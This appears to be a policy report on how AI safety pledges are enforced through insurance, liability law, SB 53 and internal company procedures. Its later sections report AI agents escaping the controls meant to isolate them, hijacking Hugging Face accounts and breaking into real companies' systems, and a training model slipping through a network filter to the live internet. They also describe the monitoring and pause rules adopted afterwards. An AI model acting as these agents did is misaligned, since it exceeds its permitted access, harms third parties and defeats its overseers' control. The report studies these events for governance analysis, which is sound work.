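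The saving from a lower insurance premium might cover modest safety measures, but not expensive ones. Suppose a policy pays up to $100 million, and a company without good controls has a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The expected claim is $2 million a year, so with a 30% margin for the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $2.6 million. If better controls halve the risk, the premium falls to $1.3 million. The saving would pay for an extra $1 million of testing, but not for the $20 million pledge in the earlier comparison of costs. Holding companies to expensive promises takes a stronger threat, such as losing insurance that customers, lenders or the law require.

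To cover AI agents, insurers need information about the risks. They set car premiums from millions of past accidents, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents, and last year's losses may be a poor guide to this year's models. Insurers also need losses they can pool, and they need an assessor they trust, because a company that wants cheap cover has a reason to exaggerate its precautions.

Pooling works when one customer's accident tells the insurer little about the next customer's. If *n* similar policies each have losses with standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely they vary), and each pair of policies has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss is

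σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With 10,000 independent policies, ρ is 0 and the result is 1% of σ, so the insurer can predict its costs closely. If ρ is only 0.1, the result is about 32% of σ, and selling more policies hardly reduces it. Losses are correlated in this way among thousands of businesses that rely on the same AI model, because one flaw can hurt all of them on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not absorb the losses from an AI failure that led to thousands of claims at once.

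Frontier developers are even harder to insure. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one source said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that makes a risk catastrophic under SB 53.

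### Exclusions and conditional cover

Many insurers responded first by trying to limit their own exposure to AI claims. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. One of WR Berkley's exclusions would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if a product merely contained it. AIG said it wanted the option to use its exclusions but had no plans to do so yet.

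Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, made it easier for insurers to exclude generative AI by releasing three forms for use from January 2026. One excludes generative AI from a business's general liability cover, including cover for injury and property damage. A narrower form excludes only harms such as defamation and invasion of privacy, and the third applies to policies for defective products and completed work. Insurers choose whether to add the forms, so their release does not show how many businesses have lost cover.

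An insurer that has excluded AI no longer loses money when AI causes harm, so it has no reason to ask about a company's tests or pay for an inspection. The company bears the loss itself, which might make it more careful than an insured company. But that incentive extends only to the value of what the company owns. A developer that could cause $500 billion in damage and has $100 billion to lose has little financial reason to worry about the other $400 billion. An insurer that covers AI on certain conditions puts its own money at risk, so it has a reason to keep checking that the company meets them.

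A few firms now sell cover of this kind. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, and two co-founders launched the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in July 2025. It has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with requirements in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. Auditors check whether a company meets the standard, and its agents are tested repeatedly to find ways to make them fail. The results help determine the terms of the company's insurance. The insurers behind the policies must pay if auditors miss something serious, so they have reason to object to lenient audits.

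Armilla, a Canadian company, works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London on narrower cover. It assesses a model before the policy begins and pays if the model later performs much worse. For example, it might pay if a chatbot answered correctly 95% of the time when Armilla tested it but its accuracy later fell to 85%.

These policies mostly cover businesses that build or use AI products against ordinary failures, such as wrong answers and leaked data. They could support pledges to test models and fix weaknesses. They have little bearing on a promise to stop developing a dangerous model, because the losses from a disaster such a model caused would far exceed what the policies pay. AI exclusions in ordinary policies may help the newer insurers find customers, because a hospital that has lost its AI coverage may refuse to buy an AI agent unless the seller can show a certificate or insurance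 of its own.

### Boilers, company directors and nuclear plants

Steam boiler insurance is the usual example of insurers making an industry safer. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine boilers before and after it insured them. An owner who ignored their advice could lose cover. But boilers kept exploding for decades, and Massachusetts wrote safety rules into law after a 1905 explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people.

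Boilers were also much easier to insure than frontier models are. There were thousands of them, they usually failed one at a time, and an engineer could look for a worn plate or a faulty valve. The comparison works fairly well for a customer-service agent that makes occasional expensive mistakes, but badly for a new model whose makers are unsure how to measure its intentions.

Insurers do not always monitor the companies they cover, even when they could. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), the legal scholars Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the business of insuring directors and officers against lawsuits, many of them from shareholders. They found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor companies' governance after selling them cover. Insurers tried to charge riskier companies more, but the differences in price were probably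 too small to change how managers behaved. Assessing an AI safety framework is more like assessing corporate governance than inspecting a boiler, because an outsider has to judge people's decisions as well as equipment.

Insurance for rare disasters may need rules like those for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of large reactors must buy the maximum private liability insurance available, which has been $500 million per site since 2024. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion, where the Act caps the industry's liability. Because each operator can lose money through another's carelessness, they all have a reason to monitor the least safe operators.

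The operators also set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. An insurer they jointly own considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums for damage to their plants. American reactors became more reliable in the following decades, but a federal regulator that could shut them down also inspected them, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

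Cristian Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that frontier AI developers should have a similar system, with compulsory insurance and limited liability for the worst accidents, whoever was at fault. AI companies already share one another's risks, as Anthropic told its investors, but they have no common fund, compulsory cover or inspectors with access to every developer. Congress created the nuclear operators' system by law, not through voluntary pledges or an executive order, and in 2024 extended it until the end of 2065.

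## Legal liability for a broken or misleading pledge

An AI company can be sued over a safety pledge, although American law has no general rule that companies must keep their public promises. A court will usually intervene only if the promise misled customers or investors, if carelessness led to harm, or if the promise was part of a bargain.

| Legal route | Who can sue | What they must show | Likely defence |
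|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them | The claim was too vague to mislead anyone, or did not matter to buyers |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general, and often consumers | Much the same; some states also ban unfair or unlawful conduct in general | The same, or that a private plaintiff lost nothing |
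| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and usually intent or recklessness; investors must also have lost money | The company warned investors, or the share price fell for another reason |
| Negligence | People the company harmed | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that resulted | The company was careful enough, or someone else caused the harm |
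| Contract | The other party to the agreement | An agreement and a breach of it | A public statement is not an agreement, or the company kept the right to change it |

The president appoints the heads of the FTC and the SEC but has no authority over state attorneys general, investors or injured people, so their claims survive a change of administration.

### Promises to customers

Lawyers saw that legal action was possible as soon as the White House announced the first commitments in July 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) points out that a company could face FTC action if it broke a public commitment. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, from another law firm, Kelley Drye, goes further, arguing that the FTC could enforce the commitments.

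The FTC considers a company's claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that affects their choices. According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), the agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the claim.

The FTC cannot fine a company for a first offence under Section 5. It can seek an order to stop the practice, and it often settles the case with a consent decree, which lets it monitor the company and seek fines for later violations. These decrees usually last 20 years. The FTC put Facebook under one in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. An AI company that breaks a voluntary pledge could likewise end up with a binding duty that lasts through several presidencies.

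The FTC would find it harder to enforce a promise to stop training a dangerous model than a privacy promise, because the company could argue that the promise about training never affected anyone's decision to buy a subscription.

The agency's interest in such cases also depends on who runs it. Trump called the Joint Commitment of September 2026 "morally binding," and Duball noticed that he left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Still, the FTC proposed a policy in July on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' behaviour against consumers' expectations, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites reports from the autumn that the FTC was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

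State attorneys general can bring similar cases without waiting for the federal government. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court may count each misleading message as a separate violation, so the total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

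### Vague promises and the right to revise

Courts dismiss many claims over broken promises because the promise was *puffery*, a boast or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In 2010 Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an investigation found that he had broken the company's ethics code. The share price fell, and a shareholder sued, claiming that publishing the code had misled investors. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that an ethics code states a company's aspirations and does not guarantee that everyone will meet them.

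Massey Energy, a coal company, did worse with more specific claims. After an explosion killed 29 people at one of its mines in 2010, investors sued over its statements that it put safety first, which it had backed with accident-rate figures. A judge allowed the case to go ahead, and the company that had since bought Massey settled for $265 million.

Most of the 2023 White House commitments would be hard to enforce by this standard. A promise to prioritise research on risks to society is close to puffery, but a court could check whether a company kept a promise to publish a report on each significant new model. xAI's numerical limit on how often a model may lie is even clearer.

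A broken promise is also not enough to prove fraud, because the plaintiff normally has to show that the company never meant to keep it. The 2023 commitments make this harder because, as Wang and colleagues observe, they describe what the companies intend to do. Statements about what a company is already doing carry more legal risk because they can be false when made, as when a company announces that it has tested a model but has not.

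A company can protect itself further by reserving the right to change its promise. The introduction to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the policy as a "living document" that the company will keep updating. Anyone who claimed to have relied on a clause being permanent would have to explain why they did so despite that statement.

Even if such a pledge counted as a contract, a case about job security suggests how a court might treat it. In 1986 Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other work if their jobs disappeared, as long as nothing materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that an employer may end such a promise after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits employees have already earned. Anthropic kept its promise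 to pause in place for more than two years and announced its removal openly, so similar reasoning would probably favour the company.

A company's right to revise a pledge does not excuse what it did before the revision. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold a children's reading programme. The agency alleged that the company had rented out customers' data after promising not to, then rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it already held. Gateway settled. Likewise, an AI company that skips a promised test cannot cure the breach by later deleting the promise.

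### Investors, injured people and business partners

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 created many new potential plaintiffs. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them, whereas investors who sue under the general ban on securities fraud must prove intent or recklessness.

A warning about what might go wrong can mislead if the problem has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned investors about privacy failures in general but had not revealed one it had already found. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed break-ins by its models during tests, which makes a similar claim over those incidents harder to bring.

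Investors can recover damages only if they lose money. Suppose a company secretly skips a promised test, releases its model a month early and gains customers. If its share price rises as a result, shareholders have no loss to claim. Securities law therefore does much less to discourage breaches that benefit the company than breaches that end in scandal or disaster.

Someone who is harmed can sue a company for negligence whether or not it made a pledge, but a pledge can help prove the case. If a company's policy called for a test, the company evidently thought the test useful and possible. American courts usually treat breaking an internal policy as evidence of carelessness, but not as proof. One reason they give is that treating it as proof would give companies an incentive to write weaker policies.

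Since January 2026, Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has also barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

Contract law is the least promising way for the general public to enforce a pledge. When a company publishes a pledge, its readers give nothing in return and normally have no agreement to enforce. The company could change this by writing the pledge into its contracts with customers, or by making it to an official who can offer something in return. OpenAI made commitments to California's attorney general in October 2025, when it needed him not to block its restructuring plan. After investigating for about a year and a half, the state obtained concessions on safety and the use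 of charitable assets, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

### SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, and some observers thought the changes weakened it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. California and the European Union have since given regulators some power over such documents.

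California's SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

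Under California law, a company commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework, fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement or fails to report a serious incident (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2026). The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A misleading statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but the law contains no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

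$1 million is very little for a large developer. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt the company more through bad publicity or as evidence in another lawsuit.

The legislature let companies decide how strict their rules would be. A company can loosen its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. The law does not define the "material modification" that triggers this duty (DLA Piper, 2025), and it makes nobody responsible for judging whether a justification is good enough. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB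 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such risk tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law.

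If the allegation is right, OpenAI broke a specific written promise, and the breach should be fairly easy to prove from public documents. If a court treated each missing tier for the three releases as a separate violation, there would be twelve violations, with a maximum total penalty of $12 million. Only the attorney general can bring that case.

Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it uses to comply with SB 53, but California could argue that the law requires Anthropic to follow both. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policy seems to fit that definition. Even if California lost that argument, Anthropic could still violate SB 53 by falsely claiming to have followed its voluntary policy, because the law's ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer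 says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company can sign the EU's code of practice to show how it will comply. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their frameworks at least once a year, record how and why each version differs from the last, and send every update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that violates the Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

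No US president can revoke either law by executive order, although Trump has tried to override state AI laws by other means.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Most of the cases against AI companies in 2026 rely on older and broader laws than SB 53. None appears to have produced a ruling on the merits by early December, so their claims remain allegations.

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accused the company and Sam Altman of deceptive practices, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In September Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

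Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that they too accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. These suits concern ordinary safety claims to customers, which consumer law is best suited to handle. A victory for the states would not establish that a company must keep a promise about catastrophic risks.

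The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has led to at least two lawsuits. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and therefore the state's Unfair Competition Law.

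Accounts of the LASST case differ. Duball calls it a class action and links it to SB 53. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which LASST relies on Section 1714.46, the separate law against blaming an autonomous AI. LASST also claims an injury of its own, which would be odd in a class action. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident instead of doing other work. It seeks injunctions and legal fees, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

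OpenAI may well dispute LASST's right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation's diverted staff time can qualify, which helps LASST. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action.

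On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal, they want a court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws on unfair business practices. They cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Halting a whole industry's research under a consumer law would be a remarkable step for a judge. The plaintiffs will also have to show how the companies' conduct harmed them in particular.

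California's own suit comes closest to testing a safety pledge. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it created a public nuisance and misled users and the public about its testing. The state is asking for an injunction, penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI complains that the state has singled it out over a problem every major lab faces.

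The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies." The complaint's title page cites unfair competition and nuisance law but not SB 53. This choice helps the state because it can seek an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, and because the nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised.

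To win on the misleading statements, Bonta will need to show that OpenAI's assurances were specific enough for people to rely on. A claim of constant monitoring is a statement of fact that OpenAI's records could disprove, while a claim to take safety seriously is probably puffery, meaning promotional language too vague to create liability.

### Liability as a reason to promise less

If a company can lose a lawsuit only over what it has promised, the safest course is to promise less. This is true even for a company that means to keep its word, because it could break a pledge by mistake. Suppose a precise pledge brings a company $10 million a year in goodwill, and the company has a 5% chance each year of accidentally breaking it. If a breach costs $100 million in court, the expected cost is $5 million a year and the pledge is worth making. If a breach costs $300 million, the expected cost is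 $15 million a year and the company is better off without the pledge.

A vaguer pledge may be better still for the company. If it brings in $6 million of goodwill and has a 0.5% chance of leading to the same $300 million loss, its expected cost is $1.5 million. That leaves an expected gain of $4.5 million, compared with an expected loss of $5 million on the precise pledge. These figures are invented, but lawyers who review a draft framework will make a similar comparison.

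A large company may respond to legal risk by publishing less, as Nike did in the early 2000s. After Nike publicly defended conditions in the factories that made its shoes, an activist named Marc Kasky sued it in California, alleging that its claims were false. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled that Nike's statements could count as commercial speech, which has less protection under the First Amendment. Nike settled for $1.5 million in 2003, before any court had decided whether the statements were true. It also withheld its corporate responsibility report for 2002, citing the ruling, and published another in 2005.

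There is little direct evidence that AI companies have done the same. Zhu found that companies removed the numbers from several danger thresholds when they revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI progress "substantially accelerating," but a later version refers only to "historical rates." The vaguer wording would be harder to enforce, but there is no evidence that fear of lawsuits prompted the change. In revisions before SB 53 took effect, 78% of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced weakened them, compared with 72% in later revisions. There were too few revisions to prove much, but this is no sign of a rush to weaken frameworks because of the law. Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.

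A legal duty to publish limits how far a company can back away from public commitments. Nike could withhold its report, but a large AI developer in California must have a framework that covers all ten subjects. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would require developers to be publicly accountable for their commitments "or face monetary penalties." A company can still write cautious answers on each subject, but it must publish them, so critics and competitors can compare them.

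OpenAI's two frameworks suggest that legal requirements can lead a company to promise more. The Midas Project says that OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework includes no assessment for loss of control. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, includes one. Its four categories of danger match the four that signatories to the EU's code of practice must assess.

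Companies also have less reason to avoid making pledges because they can be liable for harm without breaking a promise. Lowering standards across a whole industry may not protect them either. In a 1932 case, two barges had sunk in a storm because the tugboats towing them had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a reasonable precaution. An AI company that had promised nothing could lose on the same grounds if it skipped a test that a careful developer would have run.

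## Procedures and habits inside the companies

Most people who carry out a safety pledge never decide whether their company should keep it. Engineers run the tests because the tests are on the release checklist, and a manager reads the results because the checklist requires a signature. The work continues by default, and to end it, someone with authority has to cancel the tests, reassign the staff and answer objections. This effort is *k* in the earlier comparison, and a change of president does not affect it.

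### Inside Anthropic's policy

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, a named member of staff who puts the policy into practice. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, sees that the work has enough resources, and decides what the policy means where it is unclear. Other tasks recur:

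| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report on the company's models | Internal experts write it; the chief executive and the officer approve it | Every three to six months |
| Tell the board about suspected breaches of the policy | Anthropic's management | Every quarter |
| Check whether the company followed its main procedures | An outside reviewer | About once a year |
| Approve changes to the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | When the chief executive and the officer propose one |

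Some of Anthropic's rules make it awkward for the company to drop a safety precaution quietly. It must either maintain the precautions it describes in a Risk Report or report the change. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously to a choice of executives, at least one of whom does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member. Anthropic also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals, which it hopes will be a "forcing function" for work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

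When Anthropic develops a model far more capable than any whose risks it has publicly discussed, staff test it, the officer approves its release, and Anthropic publishes an analysis of its risks at the same time. The next Risk Report also covers the model. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in their reasoning. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer read the draft and the criticisms and decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board and the Trust then receive the decision, the report and the criticisms. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

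The executive who is responsible for Anthropic's sales also shares the final decision on its risks. The outside reviewer checks the procedures but not the results, so Anthropic could follow every step correctly and still release a dangerous model.

The procedures have outlasted the promise they were meant to support. Williams and Freund observe that the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, and later versions all provided for an officer and regular updates. Anthropic kept these commitments in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. They also demand much less of the company than a pause would.

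Anthropic has kept adjusting the details, publishing four more versions in the 19 weeks after the February rewrite. In April it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. In July it promised the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance.

A fixed testing schedule can also interfere with the work it is supposed to protect. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models comprehensively every three months. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that frequent testing had kept teams from improving the tests. That reason is sensible, but a company could give it for almost any reduction in testing.

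### From test to release: OpenAI's Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI took a model called Astra through a procedure of this kind. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates how capable a model is in dangerous fields such as cybersecurity. It may not release a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model rated "Critical", it must also reduce the risks sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the safeguards.

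OpenAI had practice at this. In June 2025, as its models approached the High rating for biology, it expanded its tests, brought in outside experts and tightened security. In its August 2026 statement on Astra, OpenAI called that episode a precedent and said it was "applying the same principle here." *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that by December 2025 the company was also planning as though each new model might be High. Under that assumption, staff prepare safeguards without first having to prove a model is dangerous.

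On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded from early tests that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, a rating the company "cannot rule out," according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days after confirming the rating (*Safety overview*, OpenAI, 2026).

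OpenAI had been working on the safeguards since at least early August, as two days would be far too short to build them. Outsiders can confirm that the company tested the model, rated it and announced an unwelcome result, but they cannot easily tell whether the safeguards were good enough or whether any result would have delayed the launch for long.

OpenAI's May *Frontier Governance Framework* was supposed to apply alongside the older document. If the Midas Project is right that the company never placed Astra in the newer framework's risk tiers, staff kept following the procedure they knew, and four months was not long enough for the new one to become a habit, even with legal backing.

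### Procedures kept for show

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had a less flattering explanation for why procedures last. Their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations* argued that organisations often adopt offices, plans and rules because investors, regulators and the public expect a respectable organisation to have them. The rules may get in the way of daily work, but dropping them would look bad, so managers keep them and let people work much as before, a practice called decoupling.

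Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupling lasts because nobody inspects the work closely. Managers trust one another to act in good faith, and they measure whatever is easy to measure. Their example is a hospital that treats patients instead of curing them. An AI company could likewise count the tests it has run and pay little attention to whether they made its models safer.

James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) later found decoupling in large American companies. Many had announced plans to buy back their own shares and then not done so, especially where the chief executive had more power over the board. But people can also turn an empty procedure into a real one. András Tilcsik (2010) studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had officially adopted a new way of allocating its budget and then ignored it. The agency later hired people who believed in the method, and they began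 to use it. An AI company that recruits safety researchers mainly to look responsible might find that they insist on doing real safety work.

The officer, the committee and the reports should survive whether the procedures are real or for show. The difference appears when a safety concern threatens a launch. The concern can delay the launch if the procedures are real, but if they are for show, the company launches anyway and completes the paperwork afterwards.

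### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by e-mail that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times revealed this in September 2026 in a report that The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company then added no security measures, in a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

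In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked the accounts of Hugging Face users and probed the site for weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). The main break-in came nearly two months later, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. According to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

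The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this was the second time the models had broken out, and that OpenAI's staff did not realise it until Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July. The company later published a technical report on the incident. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) identifies several warning signs in that report that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

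The two employees spoke anonymously, and the executives may remember the exchange differently. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. But its own account supports the employees' complaint. In August it wrote that it had focused on monitoring staff use of frontier models and its main training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

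These months look much like decoupling. OpenAI had a framework, an advisory group and published safety reports, but its executives still put the release date first. Yet they may not have broken the framework, which required safeguards during development only for Critical models. OpenAI had rated no model Critical before Astra, and it says Astra was not involved in the break-in (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*). California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI violated its internal policies, and a court may settle that. If OpenAI is right, the rule did not cover the tests that went wrong, and obeying it would not have helped Hugging Face.

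Staff can also become used to a danger while following every procedure. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA's engineers kept finding damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable. The engineers held their formal reviews throughout, but in 1986 a seal failed and seven people died. OpenAI's staff might similarly have grown used to agents that broke small rules, although no published evidence shows how they interpreted the early signs.

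Test procedures also failed at Meta and Anthropic, although both companies had run the tests that a careful developer is supposed to run. Meta told a model to hack an invented company inside a test environment, but the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Irregular, a contractor helping to run the tests, had mistakenly left the model with internet access. Anthropic traced three break-ins by its own models to the same mistake by Irregular.

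### The pauses of August and September 2026

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted version of this work fairly quickly. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a longer interruption. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold.

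OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. Only the second reason came from the framework, and it was still only a suspicion when OpenAI announced the pause. The company did not confirm the rating until two weeks later. It gave no start date for the pause but wrote about it in the past tense. If the two-week pause had ended by 18 August, it began no later than 4 August, at least three days before OpenAI reached its provisional view of Astra.

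The August pause was probably a response to the break-in rather than to a rating under the framework, although the provisional view did lead OpenAI to monitor Astra more closely. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and it began rewriting the document, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

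The new monitoring rules are stricter because they make pausing the default. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models being monitored. A company that spent a hypothetical $1 billion a year running those models would pay another $200 million for monitoring, far more than the cost of a report template or an officer's salary.

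The second pause began with a smaller incident on 20 September. A model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI had written a safety case for the training, a structured argument that it was safe enough to do. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that this argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet." OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

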